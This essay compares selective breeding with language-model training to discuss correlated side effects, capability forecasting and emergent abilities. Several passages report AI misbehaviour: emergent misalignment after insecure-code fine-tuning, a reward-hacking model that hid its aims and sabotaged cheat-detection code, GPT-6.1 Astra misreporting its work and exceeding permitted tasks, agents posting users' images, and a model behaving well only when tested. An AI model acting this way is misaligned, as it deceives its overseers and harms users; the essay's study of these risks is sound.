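*S*, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. *R*, the response, is how far their offspring exceed that same average. The heritability, *h*², is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on.

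Suppose the lambs in a flock average 100 pounds at a certain age, and a farmer breeds only from animals that averaged 120. The selection differential is 20 pounds. If the heritability is 0.3, the response is 0.3 × 20 = 6 pounds, and the next generation should average 106. The other 14 pounds of the parents' advantage came from good feed, luck and combinations of genes that break up when animals mate.

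The farmer can estimate heritability by measuring how closely offspring resemble their parents, or by trying a round of selection. If parents 20 pounds above average produce lambs 6 pounds above average, the heritability is 6/20 = 0.3. This calculation requires no knowledge of the genes, muscles or hormones involved. Similarly, developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, but these formulas don't explain how the network achieves that loss.

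The forecast is limited because heritability depends on the population and its environment, so a value measured in well-fed sheep may be wrong for hungry ones. Selection also gradually uses up the variation it works on. If nothing changed, the flock would average 160 pounds after ten generations, but a sensible farmer would measure heritability again long before then.

### Traits that come along with the chosen one

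A gene often affects more than one trait, so selection for one trait moves others. Geneticists call this a correlated response and can calculate it as

*R*(second trait) = *R*(first trait) × *r* × *σ*₂/*σ*₁

Here *r* is the genetic correlation, which measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ measure how widely those parts vary. Suppose genes for heavy lambs tend to shorten a sheep's fertile life, with a correlation of −0.4, and the inherited parts vary by 10 pounds and 5 months. The farmer who gains 6 pounds per generation also loses 1.2 months of fertility per generation, since 6 × (−0.4) × 5/10 = −1.2.

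A farmer who has kept fertility records can predict this loss and select against it, but one who recorded only weight will find out later. Crop breeders have had worse surprises. Boudry and Friederich mention domesticated plants, particularly potatoes, that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

Laying hens show how much the results of breeding depend on the selection criterion. A hen in a crowded cage can get more food by attacking the others, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers may be picking aggressive birds. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), William Muir housed each family of hens together and kept or rejected whole families according to how they did as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because average survival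 rose from 169 to 348 days.

Muir found the speed of the change surprising. His unselected hens lived in single cages, so the change could also have come from conditions in the group cages improving from one year to the next. In later work, selected and unselected hens lived in the same kind of group cage, and again far fewer of the selected hens died, so selection probably caused much of the change.

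The evidence for the most famous correlated response is weaker. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing only those least fearful of people and least aggressive towards them. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that 18% of pups in the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. By the late 1990s the share was 70% to 80%. Some foxes also had white patches, curly tails or floppy ears, like dogs. Many biologists concluded that selecting for tameness alone produces a whole set of traits, called the domestication syndrome.

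Lord and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the ancestors of Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Old photographs show tame and white-spotted animals decades before Belyaev began. His experiment therefore started with farmed foxes rather than wild ones, and some of the supposed by-products of selecting for tameness already existed. Those traits could have become more common by chance in a small breeding population. Lord and colleagues also found little evidence that the full set of domestication traits appears across domesticated species.

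Trut's own figures vary widely by trait. About 12% of the domesticated foxes had a white star on the face, compared with under 1% of other farmed foxes, but floppy ears were rare in both groups. Trut and her colleagues disputed the critique. Neither side doubts that the foxes became much tamer, so the experiment is good evidence that breeders can change behaviour quickly, but much weaker evidence about which other traits change with it.

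### Narrow training with wide effects

Language models provide a clearer case. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which an assistant adds security flaws to code without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave almost no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

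Before publishing, the researchers showed colleagues a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The colleagues rated the real results as highly surprising. Although the training target was clear, people who knew the field well did not foresee its side effects.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) reports a similar result in more realistic conditions. A model read documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then practised in real training environments that allowed it to cheat. As it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious people and to hide its aims. When asked to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. The researchers had taught it the tricks and picked environments with known weaknesses, so the experiment shows that faulty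 graders can lead to this behaviour, but not how often they do.

Researchers have begun to explain why the effects spread. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal pattern that is most active on text about morally dubious characters. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened it, and suppressing it reduced the bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues had to add a penalty for changing a model's behaviour elsewhere to make it misbehave only on the topic it trained on. Learning to misbehave in general lowered the loss with a smaller change to the parameters, so gradient descent tended to find that solution first.

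A shared internal pattern plays roughly the part of a gene that affects several traits. But explaining the purpose of a behaviour during training can weaken or remove its link to other behaviours, whereas a breeder cannot remove a genetic correlation this way. When Betley and colleagues repeated the training with requests that explained the flawed code was for a security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The code was the same, but giving it no longer implied bad intentions. Anthropic likewise told its model during training that cheating was acceptable in the training environments. The model went on cheating, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

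In a language model, the side effects of training a behaviour can depend on what that behaviour implies about the character who would produce it. Developers can therefore predict some side effects by guessing what else such a character would do, a method breeders don't have.

### Objections to the comparison

Selective breeding is less precise than gradient descent. A breeder waits for useful variation and then keeps or rejects an entire animal, good traits and bad together. Gradient descent should be far better at removing a particular fault, such as a tendency to attack strangers, if the training data expose it. But gradient descent on 6,000 examples of bad code also had wide effects, so its precision in lowering the loss does not prevent correlated responses.

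Critics also point out that a language model can learn concepts that no genome contains. Nothing in a dog's DNA represents what people want from a companion, so breeding could only favour simpler tendencies that usually please an owner. A language model can describe human wishes in detail, and developers can train it on written principles. This gives them a better starting point than a breeder has, but a model that can describe good conduct will not necessarily practise it, and the same understanding could help it recognise when it is being tested.

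Both objections are reasons to think that developers can shape a model more closely than breeders shape animals. A third objection is that the reassuring record of dogs is weak evidence about powerful AI, because breeding never moved animals into a setting with vastly more options. Humans did move into such a setting. Our ancestors' taste for sweet, rich food helped them survive when it was scarce, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories to satisfy the same taste. A friendly dog has never had the chance to satisfy its wishes without its owner. If it became far more intelligent than people, it might prefer to replace its owner with one it had designed to suit those wishes better.

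On this view, an assistant that behaves well in conversation may behave differently once it could seize power, and developers cannot stage a convincing test of this. A person told that he now ruled the galaxy would not believe it, and a capable model might not either. Anthropic's experiment produced a mild version of this problem. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools.

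Developers can give a model more freedom in stages and retrain it when it misbehaves, and they have more detailed records of its behaviour than breeders have ever had of an animal's. This approach works as long as each stage resembles the next. It cannot show how a model would behave if it could prevent any further correction, so the objection is strong in that case.

### What breeding predicts about abilities

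The history of breeding suggests that abilities can grow steadily and very far. Zuidhof, Schneider and colleagues (2014) raised meat chickens from a strain kept without further selection since 1957 alongside a commercial strain from 2005, on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Breeders kept choosing birds that grew well, without having to invent a new kind of chicken, and the typical bird became heavier than almost any in the original flock.

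Steady selection can also make a trait seem to appear suddenly. Some traits, such as an extra toe in guinea pigs, are either present or absent, but depend on many genes that each add a little. An animal shows the trait only if the total passes a threshold. Suppose the total follows a normal distribution and the threshold lies three standard deviations above the average. About 1 animal in 740 then has the trait. If selection raises the average by half a standard deviation per generation, the share with the trait changes as follows:

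| Generations of selection | Share of animals with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 6 | 50% |

Someone who examined ten animals per generation would probably not see the trait in the first two generations, and would then see it become common. A breeder who knew how the trait ran in families could have predicted the change.

Selective breeding works only on existing variation, so it is a better model of reinforcement learning than of pretraining. A breeder can't select for an ability that no animal shows to any degree, and reinforcement learning likewise needs attempts that differ in score. In pretraining, gradient descent can build an ability that the random starting network shows no trace of, so people who rely on the breeding comparison will probably underestimate how quickly training can create abilities and how wide a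 range it can create.

The comparison is most useful for abilities that developers did not target. If Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is right, the model's skill at attacking software was a correlated response to training in programming and reasoning. Breeders can forecast such a response without understanding its cause if they have measured both traits in earlier generations. AI developers can similarly record how security scores have changed with programming scores across earlier models. But they have far fewer models to learn from than a farmer has sheep, and a change in training methods can alter the relationship. If nobody has measured an ability, developers cannot estimate its correlation with other abilities, just as a farmer who recorded only weight cannot estimate how weight correlates with other traits.

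## How well do developers predict what a model will be able to do?

AI developers, like breeders, can forecast from earlier results. They train small models and use the results to predict how a larger one will perform. Their record is very good for the loss and mixed for scores on known tests. There is hardly any public record of predictions about abilities or behaviours that nobody has tested for yet.

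### Extrapolating the loss

A common scaling law, or fitted formula, for the loss is

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *L* is the final loss. Developers choose *a*, *b* and *c* to match the results of small runs. Because *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as computing power grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however large the run, since no model can predict every word that people write.

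Suppose three small runs, each with 100 times as much computing power as the one before, end with losses of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. If each further increase brings half the gain of the last, the remaining gains of 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to 0.5, so the floor, *c*, is 2.0. A run with 10,000 times as much computing power as the largest of the three is two more hundredfold increases away. These halve the 0.5 gap above the floor twice, to 0.125, so the predicted loss is 2.125.

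Small errors grow when the curve is extended this far. If the third run had ended at 2.52 instead of 2.50, the same calculation would predict about 2.18. Developers therefore fit the curve to more than three runs, and they have to train all of them the same way.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a formula that relates loss to computing power, using models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, and without looking at its partial results, the researchers used the formula to predict the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

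Like the power law for the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, this curve forecasts overall improvement without naming any ability that the improvement will bring.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4's programming

OpenAI also tried to predict scores on HumanEval, which mean more to users. In this test, a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. The researchers found that the average of −log(pass rate), where the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, fell roughly as a power law in computing power.

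For example, suppose a small model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. The negative logarithm of its pass rate, −ln 0.01, is 4.61. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts this number by 30%, a thousandfold increase reduces it to 1.58. The predicted pass rate is then *e*^−1.58, or about 21%. The pass rate rises slowly at first and then quickly, but its negative logarithm falls steadily enough to extrapolate.

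The researchers recorded their predictions before GPT-4 finished training, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows that the prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI says the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

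The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, developers need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed even once. Developers can't extrapolate from problems that the small models never solve, and those are the problems for which a warning would be most useful.

OpenAI also reported a case in which extending the trend would have given the wrong answer. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the examples the model sees first, the good bets won and the bad ones lost. The model then has to judge a bet whose result does not match the odds, such as a sensible bet that lost. A model that has learned to look only at the result gets this wrong.

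Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have expected GPT-4 to fail. Perhaps models first became better at copying the misleading pattern and later became good enough to avoid it.

### The dispute over test scores

Researchers call the tasks people care about "downstream tasks", to distinguish them from the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 of these from an earlier study, comparing models' scores with their loss on a validation set, which is text kept out of training. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth improvement that a simple formula could capture. On each of the others, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

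Five months later, researchers at Apple reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores on 12 tests with an average error of about two percentage points. The two teams went about the problem very differently:

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
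|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46 tasks from an earlier study | 12 popular tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming |
| Models | Existing models, trained on several different collections of text | 130 experiments of their own, with models of up to 17 billion parameters |
| What they predicted scores from | Loss on a validation set | Computing power |
| Scores close to guessing | Kept in the analysis | Left out of the fit if less than 5 points above guessing |
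| Result | A regular trend on 18 of 46 tasks | Average error of 2.0 points on models with up to 6.7 times the computing power |

The Apple team used almost the same formula as OpenAI had used for programming. Accuracy *Q* depends on computing power *C* as

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^*α*

with *A* and *α* fitted separately for each test. On multiple-choice tests they first subtracted the effect of guessing. A model that scores 40% on questions with four options is 15 points above the 25% it would get by chance, out of a possible 75, so its corrected score is 20%. The team argues that forecasters who predict the loss first, and then the score from the loss, add the errors of two steps together.

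Accuracy still varied by test. Forecasts for SciQ, a set of science questions, were off by half a point, while those for GSM8K, a school mathematics test, were off by 5.6 points. On one programming test the error was 1.5 points, but scores there were so low that this was 13% of the result.

Lourie and colleagues show that the choice of validation text can reverse which training data looks better. The earlier study had trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when the researchers measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

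The format of a test can also hide improvement. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong options. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 30%. The first spreads the remaining 70% evenly over three wrong options, so each gets about 23% and the model answers correctly. The second puts 40% on a single wrong option and answers incorrectly. A forecaster who knows only the probability of the right answer cannot predict which model will answer correctly.

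Some of the irregular results probably reflect weak measurements. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was visible in the other study, which covered a wider range. Scores on another test, CommonsenseQA, went up and down in one study but followed a smooth curve in the other, which used more answer choices and differed in several other details.

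The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The 39% figure describes one collection of tasks and models, not the chance that a leading developer's forecast will succeed, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the problems they found. But Krajewski and colleagues tested their method under favourable conditions. They trained models in a consistent way, ignored scores near chance, and predicted runs less than seven times larger than those they had fitted, compared with a thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast. Developers can expect good short-range forecasts for a test once scores on it have clearly begun to rise, but they have much less evidence to forecast from before then.

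### Forecasting without a formula

Lourie, Hu and Cho later worked with two colleagues to train a neural network that forecasts the scores of other neural networks (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). They used the records of 144 training runs, each with results on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the forecasting network predicted scores over the remaining 80% with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The standard S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the model's true loss at each later stage.

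The network's advantage came partly from using data on how well a model predicted individual words. One model might give the correct next word a probability of 50% in two passages, while another gives 90% in the first and 28% in the second. The models have learned different things, but their average losses don't show it, because both are about 0.69.

The forecasting network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, as the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%. The network handled types of model it had not been trained on, while the standard curve's error was about four times as large on these as on familiar types. But the network needs data from the first fifth of a run, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to start that run. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

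Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated what score a developer can hope to reach after all the later stages of training, given a certain amount of computing power for pretraining. They gathered results for about 7,000 models on six tests and, for each test, drew a curve that 98% of models should fall below. At 10²⁴ calculations, for example, the estimated attainable score is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

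The researchers fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next few months. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two points of the intended 98%. A curve that was far too high would also pass this check, because 100% is within two points of 98%, but a second measure that included distance from the curve was also stable. On hard mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve because developers had learned to get more out of the same amount of pretraining.

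A forecast can be wrong even when its curve fits the data well, because the relation between computing power and scores can be regular for one set of training methods and still change when someone finds a better set. Zhang and colleagues note that a new type of architecture could have the same effect.

### Predicting the gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a shorter forecasting record than pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for a formula that worked. They settled on an S-shaped curve:

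*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches, *C*mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches 45% after 5,000 chip-hours. With *B* equal to 1, the formula predicts 57.3% after 50,000 chip-hours and 58.6% after 100,000.

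In their largest experiment, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction. They measured these scores on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from the training set, so the test and training problems were of the same kind. On a curve like the one in the example, the score also rises by little more than a point in the second half of a run, so a close match there can be a less demanding test than one might expect from the number of chip-hours.

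The ceiling depends on how developers set up training. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings and fell behind later. Khatri and colleagues could often detect this by fitting curves to the early part of each run, which helps developers choose a method before paying for a long run.

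Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested such forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much computing power as in the first 200 steps. One formula was the S-shaped curve, and the other predicted the same gain for each doubling of computing power, with no ceiling.

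Over the first 200 steps, the curve without a ceiling and the S-shaped curve were often almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the other model levelled off in line with the S-shaped curve. The researchers therefore could not tell from a good fit to the early results which formula would hold later. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but erratic for programming and planning.

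Side effects were even harder to predict. When Cheng and colleagues trained models from two families on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. A developer who predicted the second model's side effects from the first's would often have been wrong even about their direction.

### Abilities and behaviour without a forecast

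Forecasting an ability that nobody has tested for is awkward, because anyone who can describe the ability can usually write a test for it. The best evidence would be dated lists, written before training, of what developers expected a model to be able to do and how they expected it to behave. People could then check the finished model against the list and count what was missing from the list. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. Few such lists seem to be public.

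Outsiders know about many cases only from tests of finished models, as with Mythos Preview's security skills. In a more recent case, involving behaviour, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that on 28 September OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had been more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do.

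OpenAI was clearly looking for such problems, so it knew this type of behaviour was possible, but it apparently did not foresee that the new model would be worse than the old one. The planned launch date is weak evidence that the company expected the model to pass, since companies can set dates on the condition that tests go well.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to let a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits. If training for persistence also made the model more likely to ignore limits, the problem would resemble a correlated response in breeding, where selecting for one trait also changes another. This is a guess, because OpenAI had not yet established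 the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will investigate the problem, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour.

Engadget also reports that OpenAI found more than 50 instances in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to photo-sharing websites. Few people would have thought to test for this before it happened, though such a test is easy to write afterward.

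Such cases show that developers are sometimes surprised, but they are a poor guide to how often. Surprising results make better news than expected ones, and a company may want to present a new ability as astonishing, or a fault as something nobody could have anticipated. Suppose a developer makes 200 forecasts, of which 190 are right and 10 are badly wrong. If half of the failures become public but only one in fifty of the successes does, outsiders will hear of about five failures and four successes. More than half of the forecasts they know about will have failed, although the true failure rate was 5%.

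Other biases make developers' predictions look better than they are. Companies can keep embarrassing failures private, and researchers are more likely to publish a scaling law that works. Abilities that nobody has discovered yet are missing from any count of surprises. The survey that Betley and colleagues ran before publishing their work on emergent misalignment was more informative than surprise reported afterwards, but it covered only one set of experiments.

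### The record of outside forecasters

Predictions by people outside the leading companies are better documented, because public surveys ask for numbers and dates. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions about AI progress in 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts. The starting values include results from OpenAI's o3 model where available.

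| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
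| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for research problems and mathematics were almost exactly right, and only the security forecast was off by as much as 20 points. The five test scores tend to rise together, so predicting several correctly is less impressive than if they were unrelated.

The forecasters were less accurate about the effects of these abilities. They expected revenue to grow two- or threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold from its actual level at the end of 2024. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. That one outcome doesn't prove the 30% forecast wrong, but Epoch AI found that many participants had doubted that models could help non-experts much. It also cites a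 study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, had badly underestimated this kind of help.

Even a skilled forecaster working from a well-known trend can be wrong within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The best model's time horizon when she made the forecast was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a one in five chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours.

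The following month, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative. METR had just estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after the previous leader. She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

The new measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was compatible with almost no progress since January. Cotra relied more on the individual results. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours. She also doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure models through the end of the year. By June, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating, so there may be no reliable way to tell which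 of her two forecasts was closer.

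## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models improve?

Developers can use smaller models to forecast a larger model's test score only once the smaller models do better than chance. Some scores stay near chance across many model sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers have argued for years over whether the models change that suddenly or whether the tests make gradual progress look abrupt.

### The claim of emergent capabilities

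*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper lists dozens of examples. On an arithmetic test that included adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, a Google model, the rise came at 68 billion.

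The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault and proposed a different design. That redesign proved unnecessary for beating chance, which Google's PaLM later did with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture.

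Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection to their claim, which is that a test that accepts only exact answers can hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not risen. But they thought this explained only part of the pattern, because scores also rose sharply on tests where the model just had to choose among given options.

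### All-or-nothing scoring

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the objection into a general explanation. If a correct answer requires *L* correct steps, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, then it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^*L*. For 20 steps, the formula gives:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that the whole answer is correct | Average attempts per correct answer |
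|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% | 87 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% | 8 |
| 0.98 | 19.6 | 67% | 1.5 |

The number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of a correct answer rises almost sixtyfold. A short test exaggerates the effect. On a test of 50 questions, a model that succeeds 1.2% of the time is more likely than not to score zero, which makes it seem to lack the ability. The formula treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which real steps are not, but it approximates the published curves well.

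The researchers tested the explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two strict scoring rules. Finally, they deliberately created the appearance of a jump in some image networks. The networks improved steadily at reconstructing pictures, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

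Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported cases of emergent capabilities were products of the scoring, but not that models cannot have such capabilities. They also acknowledged that the best way to score a model depends on what people want from it. Someone who asks a model to repair a program has little use for a repair with 18 of its 20 steps right. Between the first and last rows of the table, the model goes from nearly useless to useful, even though nothing inside it has changed abruptly.

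The same is true of dangerous tasks. Opus 4.6 was already completing, on average, half the steps in AISI's simulated attack before Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all. Counting steps gave some warning that a complete attack was getting closer, but the evaluators first had to think of the attack and divide it into steps.

Scoring with partial credit does not always make improvement look gradual. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models scored during training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Scores began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared when the researchers gave partial credit by measuring the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

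### Sudden changes inside a network

Researchers can also look for abrupt changes inside the network as it trains. In a transformer, attention heads determine which earlier pieces of text affect the processing of the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a pair of heads that continues repeated patterns. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the first head attaches to each word a record of the word before it. The second, called the induction head, uses these records to find the word that followed "cat" last time, and makes "sat" more likely to come next.

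Language models of every size studied, except those with only one layer, formed induction heads during a short period early in training. During the same period, the models gained most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text, though the training loss showed only a bump. Architectural changes that altered when the heads could form shifted the improvement by the same amount, and disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence is only correlational.

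The change is probably abrupt because neither head is much use without the other. As in the network with two parameters that both start at zero, gradient descent has little to guide it until both parts have begun to work. The timing can still follow a rule. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that time.

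In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) report an even stranger case, called "grokking", in small networks trained on tables of calculations. A network could learn its training examples and still do no better than chance on new ones. Then, sometimes long afterwards, it began to answer the new ones perfectly.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) analysed such a network. The network had learned to use trigonometry to do addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. The researchers then measured how much of this mechanism was present at each earlier stage of training. It had grown steadily while the score on new examples stayed flat. The score jumped only afterwards, when weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero, removed the memorised answers.

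Language models may have similar delays. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) followed models with 35 to 130 million parameters as they learned five grammatical patterns. The models became accurate first on examples that the researchers classed as covered by the training text, and later on the rest.

Even when an ability grows steadily beneath a flat score, developers may not be able to see it coming. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, explains that researchers usually derive measures of this growth from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. They could use such a measure to watch another network learn the same ability, but it would not have warned them the first time.

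### Identical training with different results

Two training runs can differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting parameters and usually the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into those that had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers and those that had not. The split remained under a measure that gave partial credit, so strict scoring had not created it.

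As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones zero, and the chance of success at three increasing sizes is 20%, 50% and 80%. The average score rises smoothly, from 18% to 45% to 72%. But a researcher who trains one network of each size has a 32% chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8) of seeing two failures followed by a success, which looks like an emergent capability, and a 20% chance of seeing a larger network fail where a smaller one succeeded.

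The seed can also determine which of two rules a network learns. English speakers turn "The cat that can swim will sleep" into a question by moving the main verb's auxiliary, "will", to the front. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence and produces "Can the cat that swim will sleep?" Zhao and colleagues trained networks on questions that fitted both rules. In one set-up, most of the larger networks applied the correct rule to every new sentence, while a few never did.

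Full-sized language models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so researchers reset the last part of a half-billion-parameter model in 80 different ways and trained each version further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data, some versions learned to answer in the required format and others scored almost nothing. All 80 versions of a model three times as large learned the format.

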